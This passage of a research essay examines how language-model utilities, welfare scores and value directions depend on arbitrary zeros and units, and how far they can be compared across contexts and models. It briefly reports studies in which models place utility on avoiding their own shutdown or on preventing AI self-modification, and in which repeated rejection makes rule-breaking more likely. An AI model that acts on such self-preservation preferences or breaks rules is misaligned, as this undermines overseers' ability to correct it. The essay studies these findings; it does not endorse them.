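Jhaveri and colleagues also criticise the Center's definition because it does not specify which kinds of behaviour count. This matters for the zero because ending a conversation and reporting a low mood could begin at different points. They define functional welfare relative to a set of the model's goals, so the same conversation could go well for one goal and badly for another. In their experiments with Gemma 3 27B, repeatedly rejecting the model's answers raised several signs of frustration and made rule-breaking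 more likely. This finding does not require a zero, because it compares the same model with and without rejection.

Training may also explain some of the agreement. Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, reports the researchers' warning that developers reward models for answers that people find emotionally appropriate. A model that learned to sound grateful for thanks and distressed by abuse might do so in both its ratings and its choices. The philosopher Jeff Sebo told Gioino that it is unclear whether the model expresses feelings of its own or plays a character who would have them. The measurements stand either way, but the zero point they locate could be the character's rather than the model's.

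### An index that needs a zero but no unit

The AI Wellbeing Index ranks models by the share of conversations that do not produce what the Center calls "confidently negative experiences". According to Gioino, the index uses 500 realistic conversations, and among the leading models Grok 4.2 ranked highest and Gemini 3.1 Pro lowest.

We can compare the share of conversations that aren't negative for each model without a common unit of utility. If one model's utilities for four conversations are 3, 1, −1 and −2, and another's are 30, 10, −10 and −20, both score 50%, whether or not the second model feels anything more strongly. But the share does depend on where each model's zero is. If we add 1.5 to the first model's utilities, only one conversation remains negative, and its score rises to 75%.

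The word "confidently" adds another condition. If it means that an estimate lies some number of standard errors below zero, a change of unit doesn't matter, because the estimate and its error scale by the same factor. If it means that the estimate lies below a fixed utility, such as −0.5, the index needs a common unit. In either case, uncertain experiences count in a model's favour.

This may affect the finding that, within each model family, the smaller model scored higher than the larger one. Richard Ren, the study's lead author, told Gioino that larger models may register rudeness more acutely and find tedious tasks more boring. Alternatively, smaller models may give less consistent answers, so fewer of their experiences are clearly negative. Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that smaller models were less decisive in their choices. Also reporting the share of confidently positive experiences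 would help separate the two explanations, because that share should be higher if smaller models are happier and lower if their answers are less consistent.

### Neutral points in research on people

Researchers who study human wellbeing have faced the same problem for longer, since they often ask people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. According to the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charities by their effect on wellbeing, using these ratings to compare improvements in people's lives requires assuming that a 6 means the same for different people and that each step on the scale is equally large. Weighing a better life against a longer one also requires a neutral point, at which living is as good as not existing. The institute considers the evidence on all three issues "critically scarce".

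Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, collected eight estimates of the neutral point, which ranged from 0.56 to 6.05 and averaged 2.82. Much of the variation came from the question. Six of the estimates were as follows:

| What researchers asked about | Neutral point, 0 to 10 | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| The level that is worse than dying | 0.56 | 70 people in Ghana and Kenya |
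| The level at which life is no longer worth living | 1.26 | 79 people in the UK |
| Trading length of life against its quality | 2.00 | 75 people in the UK |
| The level above which one would rather be alive than dead | 2.49 | 35 people, probably in the UK |
| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 5.30 | 128 people in the UK |
| The lowest acceptable level for living an extra year | 6.05 | 101 people, probably in the UK |

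The choice of neutral point has large consequences. Suppose a treatment gives someone 30 more years at a satisfaction of 7. With a neutral point of 5, the gain is (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 satisfaction-years. With a neutral point of 2, it is 150. The treatment becomes 2.5 times as valuable, "even though no fact of the matter has changed", as Dupret and Plant put it.

Both ends of the range have implications that are hard to accept. A neutral point of 5 implies that living longer would be bad for the many people who report less than 5, while a neutral point of 0 implies that no life could be bad, however painful. Dupret and Plant doubt that there is a single neutral point for all measures. They suggest that if wellbeing consists of happiness, the natural zero is where a person is neither happy nor unhappy. If it consists of a person's judgement of their own life, people may be entitled to set the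 zero themselves.

The measures for language models mix similar questions. Measuring whether a model ends a conversation is closest to asking whether an experience is worth continuing, while using the midpoint of a mood rating is closest to asking about a balance of good and bad. In one pilot survey of people, the neutral point was 1.26 for the first kind of question and 5.30 for the second. We have no reason to assume that the two points would coincide in a language model, so anyone who claims that a task is "bad for the model" should specify which question they used to set the neutral point.

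### Scores from reward models

A related ambiguity arises in the numbers that developers use for training. A reward model is a network that scores answers to a prompt. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, together with a record of which answer people preferred. If r(p, y) is the score of answer y to prompt p, the usual formula is

P(y₁ over y₂ | p) = s( r(p, y₁) − r(p, y₂) ),

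where s is the logistic function. Adding any number c(p) to all the scores for one prompt leaves their differences the same, and this number can be different for every prompt. Suppose two recipes score 5 and 3, and two poems score 1 and −1. Adding 10 to the scores of the poems gives 11 and 9 and predicts exactly the same preferences. The comparisons therefore cannot tell us whether the better poem is more valuable than the better recipe.

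The utilities of Mazeika and colleagues have only one free constant because their comparisons link all 500 outcomes, directly or through others. When raters see only answers to the same prompt, they never compare a poem with a recipe, so each prompt has its own free constant. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* also took its comparisons from within sets of scenarios that workers ranked. A trained network will still give scores that can be compared across prompts or sets, but any pattern in those comparisons comes from how the network generalises, not from what people chose.

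The constants usually make no difference to the language model that developers train with these scores. A common method rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving away from its original probabilities π₀, with a strength β. The best possible result gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y | p) · exp( r(p, y)/β ).

Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt multiplies each answer's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one. But if researchers fit a probe to a reward model's scores on many different prompts, the probe may partly learn these arbitrary constants. Subtracting each prompt's average score before fitting would remove them.

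### Rewards that differ while behaviour stays the same

In reinforcement learning, an agent moves from one state to another and receives a reward at each step. It tries to maximise the total, usually with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, they proved that one kind of addition never changes which behaviour is best. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s, and adds

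γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. (This Φ has nothing to do with the cumulative normal distribution.) Over a whole sequence of moves, the potential that the agent gains on entering a state cancels against what it loses on leaving. If the final state has a potential of zero, all that remains is −Φ of the starting state, which no later action can affect.

Suppose a delivery robot can reach its destination over a hill or by a road. Let γ be 1, and let the potential be 12 on the hill, −5 on the road, and 0 at the start and the destination.

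| Move | Original reward | Added reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to hill | 0 | +12 | 12 |
| Hill to destination | 10 | −12 | −2 |
| Start to road | 4 | −5 | −1 |
| Road to destination | 3 | +5 | 8 |

The hill route earns 10 in total and the road 7, both before and after the change, so the best behaviour is the same. The rewards for single moves are quite different, and half of them have gone from zero or positive to negative. The value of a state, which is the total reward still to come, also changes. The hill's value falls from 10 to −2, and the road's rises from 3 to 8. Someone who read the new values from a network might conclude that the robot prefers to be on the road, although it always takes the hill.

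The comparison between actions in the same state survives. At the start, going over the hill beats taking the road by 3 under both sets of rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that for any added reward that does not come from a potential, there is some environment and some original reward for which it changes the best behaviour.

A negative value doesn't necessarily mean that the agent would prefer to stop. If the robot can stop on the hill for an original reward of 0, stopping also loses the hill's potential, so its new value is −12, compared with −2 for carrying on. Carrying on is better by 10 in both versions. By contrast, adding the same amount to the reward for every step can change behaviour if the agent controls how many steps it takes. An agent that earns 1 per step and 0 for stopping should continue, but if we subtract 2 from each step and leave stopping at 0, it should stop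 at once. A stop button can therefore show whether continuing is better than stopping in the same state, but the sign of a reward or value inside the network can't show this by itself.

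## Whether values can be compared across contexts, personas and models

Many claims about a model's values are comparisons. Examples are that a model values human life more when it writes a school essay than when it writes a Reddit post, that two models share a direction for honesty, or that one model cares more than another about its own survival. The first claim concerns a single set of weights, so both writing tasks produce activations in the same coordinates and we can apply one probe to both. Two separately trained models have no coordinates in common, so comparing their directions requires a map from one activation space to the other. Saying that one model cares more than another also requires a common unit of utility. Even within one model, comparing utilities across contexts requires a common unit, because researchers fit utilities separately for each context, and every fit has its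 own arbitrary unit and zero.

### One model, five writing tasks

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, gave five models the same two-option questions under five conditions. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In four conditions, the researchers assigned the model a writing task (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script) and told it to reason within that task before choosing A or B. In the fifth, which they call neutral, they gave the model only the question.

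In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, including vibes and life expectancy. The other experiment followed the method of Mazeika and colleagues with 50 outcomes, including averting a death in one of seven regions, receiving or owing money, and stopping the model's own shutdown. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs of outcomes 20 times in each context. The two experiments produced more than 1.2 million choices.

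The broad order of the 50 outcomes was similar across writing tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but the finer order varied. About 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and among the outcomes about human life, the rank correlation between two of Qwen's contexts fell to 0.42. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given region for six of the seven regions when it wrote a school essay, for two when it wrote a vlog script, and for none under the other three conditions. Changing the unit or zero can't explain these differences because it doesn't affect order.

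To compare strength across five contexts, Trhlik and colleagues took each pair of outcomes, divided one utility by the other in each context, ignored the sign, and compared the largest ratio with the smallest. In the median pair, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest, which is the study's best-known figure. The median was 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When only two contexts are compared at a time, the ratios typically differ by a factor of 1.55.

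A ratio of two utilities normally means nothing, because the zero is arbitrary. Trhlik and colleagues therefore included "no change" among the outcomes and set its utility to zero in every context. Each of their ratios is thus a ratio of differences,

(μ(A) − μ(no change)) / (μ(B) − μ(no change)),

which survives any change of unit or zero. The price is that every ratio depends on that one outcome. Suppose A and B lie 4 and 2 above "no change" in the neutral context, and the Reddit context raises "no change" by 1 and leaves the other 49 outcomes alone. The ratio goes from 2 to 3, although nothing has changed between A and B. Ignoring the sign can also hide a real change. If A moves from 1 above "no change" to 1 below it, the model has gone from welcoming A to wanting to avoid it, but the size of the ratio stays the same.

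Trhlik and colleagues call these ratios of utilities exchange rates, but Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rates compare quantities of goods. The utility of saving a life, divided by that of receiving $1 million or $100 million, varied across contexts by a median factor of 1.89, and Trhlik and colleagues infer that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double. That follows only if utility is proportional to money. Suppose instead that $100, $10,000, $1 million and $100 million have utilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4. If saving a life has a utility of 4 in one context and 2 in another, its ratio to $1 million halves, but its monetary equivalent falls from $100 million to $10,000.

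The researchers ran controls on the country comparisons with Llama-3.3-70B to check whether incidental changes to the prompt would have similar effects. Rewording the question made a significant difference in 3 of 30 tests, and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150, which is about what chance would produce. Changing the writing task made a significant difference in 22 of 60. This is good evidence that context affects the rankings of countries, but it doesn't show how much of the 2.47 is noise. The largest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the smallest, and if each ratio were off by about 20%, it would typically be 1.6 times the smallest even if the context had no effect. Computing the same figure from five paraphrases of a single context would help estimate the noise.

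### A new description or a new quantity

A new writing task changes the text the model receives but not its weights or coordinates, so it is not a change of representation, and the strict test does not require the model's answers to agree across tasks. Changing the unit and zero point could not turn one context's utilities into another's, because their order differs. The measured quantity has changed, so "the model's values" may never have referred to a single quantity.

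*What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) defines a measurement as stable if all legitimate ways of carrying it out agree, up to the admissible transformations of the scale, in every context where the quantity is supposed to stay the same. Two thermometers that differ as Celsius and Fahrenheit do would pass, because changing the unit and zero point removes the difference, but they would fail if some disagreement remained after any such change. Applying the definition requires someone to say beforehand which contexts should make no difference. A thermometer on the ground and one in the air may disagree without either being wrong, because surface temperature and air temperature are different quantities.

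Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, introduced typing errors, renamed the options, and placed the questions after long software logs, all changes that clearly should make no difference. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated throughout. Writing tasks are a harder case because a vlog script, for example, contains words for the user to speak, so the model may choose what it expects that person to say. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the model's preferences shift or only its guess about what the user wants. This matters a great deal for claims about what the model values, even though it is unimportant for predicting what the model will put in a vlog script.

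There is no special reason to treat a model's answers to a question asked without context as its true values. This neutral condition produced the second most unusual rankings of outcomes, after the Reddit condition. In the country experiment, all five models leaned further than average towards the Global North in the neutral condition, and further than average towards the Global South when writing vlog scripts.

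Personas are a more extreme case. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians. The utilities of its Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez personas correlated at 0.98, but those of its Sanders and Donald Trump personas correlated at only 0.13. Nobody would report either persona's utilities as Llama's own values. Because the personas share weights, researchers can also look inside the network for something they have in common, as Gilg and colleagues did by applying a probe trained on one persona to another.

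### Two training runs and an unknown rotation

Separate training runs don't offer this shortcut. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model with a 512-coordinate residual stream, each trained from a different random start. McCann used sparse autoencoders, which contain both kinds of vector discussed earlier. The encoder reads an activation with one probe per feature, and the decoder rebuilds it by adding one displacement per active feature.

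McCann trained an autoencoder on one copy's activations, applied it to another's, and measured the explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. The autoencoder scored below 0 at every layer from the second block onwards.

McCann then searched for the rotation R that brings the two copies' activations closest together. If X and Y hold their activations for the same tokens, one token per row, R minimises

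‖XR − Y‖²,

the sum of the squared differences. This is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has a direct solution. One writes XᵀY as USVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, and sets R = UVᵀ. After this single rotation, the borrowed autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

This is roughly what we should expect on the strict view. Random starting weights favour no direction, so two training runs that learn the same feature are unlikely to place it along the same direction. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between a vector and a randomly rotated copy is usually within about 0.04 of zero. If the honesty directions of two runs had a cosine of 0.02, we would therefore learn nothing about whether the runs represent honesty in the same way.

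The evidence that individual features match is weaker. *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann's shorter account of the work, reports that the autoencoder also explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. A high score after rotation therefore shows mainly that R lined up the directions in which the two copies vary most. Comparing which tokens activate the features would test whether they match.

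McCann also argues that R is indistinguishable from a uniformly random rotation. Its average distance from the identity (the matrix that changes nothing) was 31.99, close to the predicted √(2 × 512) = 32, and its eigenvalues were spread around the unit circle as expected. But some very orderly changes give similar results on both checks. For example, moving every coordinate up one place, with the last becoming the first, gives a distance of exactly 32 and evenly spaced eigenvalues. McCann separately rules out renumberings of the coordinates, since the nearest one is 29.6 away from R, but other orderly changes remain possible.

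McCann paired each decoder vector from one copy with its closest match in another, without rotating anything, and found an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. This is difficult to reconcile with a random rotation, because the closest match among several thousand randomly rotated vectors in 512 dimensions would typically have a cosine below 0.2. The match may be because the autoencoders started from the same random numbers and their decoders moved little during training, in which case the decoders would match regardless of what the language models had learned. McCann also reports that steering vectors copied between the models worked in reverse, but a random rotation should make them push a behaviour up as often as down.

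These models have at most 71 million weights, and McCann calls testing models with more than 10 billion the main open question. A single comparison suggests that even two saved versions from one training run may need a map between them. An autoencoder trained on one saved version of Pythia scored −0.86 on another, and 0.73 after a rotation. However, Berg and Kaiser took valence vectors from saved versions of OLMo-2-32B and found cosines close to 1, so those versions evidently shared their coordinates, at least for valence.

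### What similarity measures ignore

Researchers often summarise how similar two activation spaces are with one number, but the common measures differ in which changes of representation affect them. The Procrustes distance is the smallest value of ‖XR − Y‖ over all rotations and reflections R, where X and Y are the two sets of activations, so it doesn't change when either set is rotated or reflected. If the activations are first centred and scaled to a standard size, shifts and uniform rescaling don't affect it either.

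Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, measures whether inputs with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. For centred activations, its linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ ).

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar two sets of activations are, does not change when either set is rotated, reflected, shifted or uniformly rescaled, but it can change when one coordinate is stretched more than another. Suppose X has two uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, and Y is the same data with the first coordinate tripled. Their CKA is 0.78 rather than 1, although either set of activations can be recovered exactly from the other.

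Two models can also have a high CKA when their values are completely different. Suppose each model has one coordinate for the topic of a text, with a variance of 100, and one for the model's preference, with a variance of 1. If the topic coordinates agree perfectly and the preference coordinates are unrelated, CKA is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999, because it gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance.

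Some measures of similarity between models don't change under any invertible linear map of the activations. One example is how well a linear map can predict one model's activations from the other's. On small samples, such measures give a perfect score to any two models. Suppose two inputs have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first model, and (5, 2) and (−1, 7) in the second. The matrix with rows (5, 2) and (−1, 7) converts the first pair into the second exactly, and a matrix like this exists whatever the second model's activations are. In general, if there are no more inputs than coordinates, the first model's activations X are normally linearly independent, so some matrix B satisfies XB = Y for any activations Y in the second model. With 200 prompts and 5,376 coordinates, a linear map could fit pure noise. To avoid this, researchers can use many more inputs than coordinates, restrict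 the maps, or test each map on new inputs.

Even a sound measure of similarity needs a baseline for judging whether a score is high. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, build one by altering parts of a model that play no role in a given task. They then check whether the model resembles its own altered versions more than a second model. If it doesn't, they conclude that the two models solve the task in the same way. They tested this on the task of identifying which of two people in a sentence received something. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different internal circuits for this task. On a scale from 0 to 1, average agreement was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them.

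Sun and Toneva also tested the method on transformers they had programmed by hand to check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sorted the list and two checked it for duplicates. All their variants were at least 96% accurate, but agreement averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and only 0.01 between the two groups. So networks can give nearly the same answers while computing them quite differently.

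### Whether equal outputs require similar activations

At the last layer of a language model, the outputs do constrain the activations. Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Diederik Kingma proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2021) that if two models of a broad class have identical outputs, a linear map relates their final representations, provided the data are varied enough. For a softmax, the argument is short. Equal probabilities imply equal log-odds for any two tokens y and z, so

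λ·(γ_y − γ_z) = λ′·(γ′_y − γ′_z),

where λ and γ are the context and token vectors of one model and λ′ and γ′ those of the other. Choose as many pairs of tokens as there are dimensions, with differences that are linearly independent in both models, and write the differences as the rows of matrices L and L′. Then Lλ = L′λ′ for every context, and λ′ = L′⁻¹Lλ. The same matrix L′⁻¹L works for all contexts.

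Two models with identical outputs therefore match at the last layer on everything that an invertible linear map preserves, such as the scores of a converted probe, but their angles may differ. The theorem doesn't cover the middle layers, where researchers find most value directions.

Real models never have exactly the same outputs, and nearly equal outputs guarantee much less about their representations than identical outputs would. Beatrix Nielsen and colleagues proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that a small Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' predictions does not ensure similar representations. For example, if one model gives a rare token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the difference adds less than 0.00001 to the divergence. But the token's log-odds differ by 6.9, so the vectors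 that produce them must differ too. Two models that write almost indistinguishable text may therefore need quite different steering vectors.

### Whether models' utilities converge

Comparing utilities doesn't require a map between models, since every model ranks the same list of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues treated each model's 500 utilities as a vector and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of models. More capable models had more similar utilities. They call this utility convergence and suspect that overlapping training data cause it.

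Cosine similarity is a risky way to compare utilities because it depends on where the zero is set. If two models have opposite preferences over three outcomes, with utilities (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1), their cosine is −1. Adding 10 to every utility changes none of the predicted choices, but the vectors become (9, 10, 11) and (11, 10, 9), and their cosine rises to 298/302, or 0.99. The Pearson correlation is −1 in both cases because it subtracts each vector's mean first. It also ignores differences in unit. *Machine individuality* (2026) relies on this to compare models' ratings of words with human ratings, including for one trait where the models used a scale from −3 to 3 and the human ratings ran from 0 to 1.

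If the utilities in each vector average zero, the cosine equals the correlation. Mazeika and colleagues don't mention centring where they describe the comparison, but their utilities were probably at least roughly centred. They call the cosines correlations, and they give the range of the utilities as about −3 to 3. The fitting method also tends to keep utilities centred. Thurstone's formula depends on the options' means only through their difference, so each comparison raises one mean exactly as much as it lowers the other. If the means start with an average of zero, plain gradient descent will keep it there. In later work, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* explicitly centres the utilities for each model and each group of outcomes, and *Extracting utility functions from LLMs*, an independent reimplementation, also scales them to a standard deviation of 1. The convergence result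 is therefore probably not an artefact of where zero was set, and reporting Pearson correlations would remove the doubt.

Mazeika and colleagues support the result with a second measure, the standard deviation of each outcome's utility among models of similar capability. It falls as capability rises. This measure depends on the unit and zero point chosen for each model's utilities. Standardising the utilities removes this dependence, but the measure then adds little evidence beyond the correlation r between models' utilities, because the mean squared difference between two standardised vectors is 2(1 − r).

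Noise could also produce some of the convergence. If two models' fitted utilities contain independent errors, the observed correlation is approximately

r_observed = r_true · √(q₁q₂),

where q₁ and q₂ are the correlations between two separate fits of the same model. Two small models with identical values and q = 0.5 would appear to correlate at 0.5, and two large ones with q = 0.95 would appear to correlate at 0.95. Smaller models do choose less consistently, so their utilities may look less alike even if their underlying preferences are not. Fitting each model twice, on separate sets of answers, would make it possible to correct for this.

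A high correlation over a varied list can also hide disagreement about the outcomes that matter most. Mazeika and colleagues' list runs from receiving $10 to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and any two models that rank such extremes sensibly will correlate well. In the writing-task experiment, too, agreement was near-perfect overall but much lower among the outcomes about human life.

Some outcomes on the list differ from model to model. In "You receive $500,000", the recipient is whichever model is being asked. If two models both gave a high utility to "you avoid being shut down", their utilities would agree, but each would refer to that model's own survival, so the models could come into conflict over a single server.

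### Why choices give no common unit

Correlations cannot show that one model cares more than another, because they do not depend on the units in which each model's values are measured. Economists and philosophers have long faced the same problem when comparing people. Ann's and Bob's choices do not determine the units of their utilities, so we cannot infer from those choices how many of Ann's units equal one of Bob's.

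We could take the noise in each model's choices as the unit, but that assumes that a more decisive model cares more. We could instead rescale every utility function to the same size, and *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* lists several rules for doing so. One sets the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes to 1. Another sets the difference between the best outcome and the average to 1. This second difference is what an agent that didn't know its own preferences would gain by learning them, since it could otherwise only choose at random. A third kind fixes the spread of the utilities, for example by setting their standard deviation to 1.

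These rules can disagree about which model's preference is stronger. Suppose model A gives four outcomes utilities of 10, 0, 0 and 0, and model B gives them 0, 10, 10 and 0. A prefers the first outcome to the second, and B has the opposite preference.

| What the rule sets to 1 | Strength of A's preference | Strength of B's preference | Stronger preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 1.00 | 1.00 | equal |
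| Standard deviation | 2.31 | 2.00 | A |
| Best minus average | 1.33 | 2.00 | B |

The result also depends on which outcomes are on the list. If we add a disaster that B rates at −90 and A at 0, the distance between B's best and worst outcomes grows from 10 to 100. Under the first rule, the strength of B's preference falls from 1 to 0.1, although B's ratings of the original outcomes haven't changed. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* applies similar rules to the policies an agent could follow, rather than to a list of outcomes. This makes the choice of list less arbitrary, but the result then depends on what the agent can do and, for rules that use averages or variances, on how likely we take each policy to be.

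Standardised utilities still support relative claims. If avoiding shutdown has a standardised utility of 2.1 in one model and 1.4 in another, it stands out from the other outcomes more in the first model than in the second. Exchange rates also allow comparisons without a common unit of utility. If one model treats a cure for a disease as being as valuable as $1 million and another as $10 million, the models do trade off cures and money differently, but the second may care more about the cure or less about the money.

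### Adding up wellbeing

Adding values across individuals requires more than a common unit. *The Sum of Well-Being* (Nebel, 2023) distinguishes comparing people's gains and losses from comparing how well off they are. With a common unit, we can say that a change helps Ann twice as much as it harms Bob, but we can't say that Ann is better off than Bob unless their levels are comparable too. Even comparable levels don't give us a total. Two objects at 2 °C do not have a combined temperature of 4 °C, because 0 °C is not an absence of temperature.

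For a fixed group, the ranking of outcomes by their totals doesn't depend on where zero is set, because moving it changes every total by the same amount. Nebel points out that this is only a ranking of summed gains and losses. When groups differ in size, the ranking can depend on where zero is set. Three individuals at 2 have a total of 6, and five at 1 have a total of 5. Adding 1 to everyone's level makes the totals 9 and 10, so the larger group now has the higher total.

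Some philosophers propose choosing a natural level of wellbeing, such as that of a life that makes the world neither better nor worse, and calling it zero. Nebel replies that "merely calling some temperature zero doesn't make it zero temperature". We would need a reason to think that a life at that level contains no wellbeing.

For length and mass, the zero comes from a way of combining objects. Laying two rods end to end gives a rod whose length is the sum of theirs, and a rod would have zero length if adding it to any other rod left the other's length unchanged. Nebel looks for a similar operation for wellbeing, such as joining periods within a life, or placing whole lives side by side or one after another. Each option commits us to controversial views about what is good. Nebel concludes only that we cannot take for granted that wellbeing has a sum.

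Part of the problem disappears when we compare copies of a single model. If a thousand copies with the same weights process the same prompt, one set of utilities describes them all, and it would be odd to say that one copy's preferences are stronger than another's. The copies therefore share a unit, but we still need a zero point to tell whether each copy's wellbeing is positive or negative, and so whether running another thousand would raise or lower the total. Even if a stop button showed where a model is indifferent between continuing and ending a conversation, on Nebel's argument we would still need a reason to treat that point as zero wellbeing.
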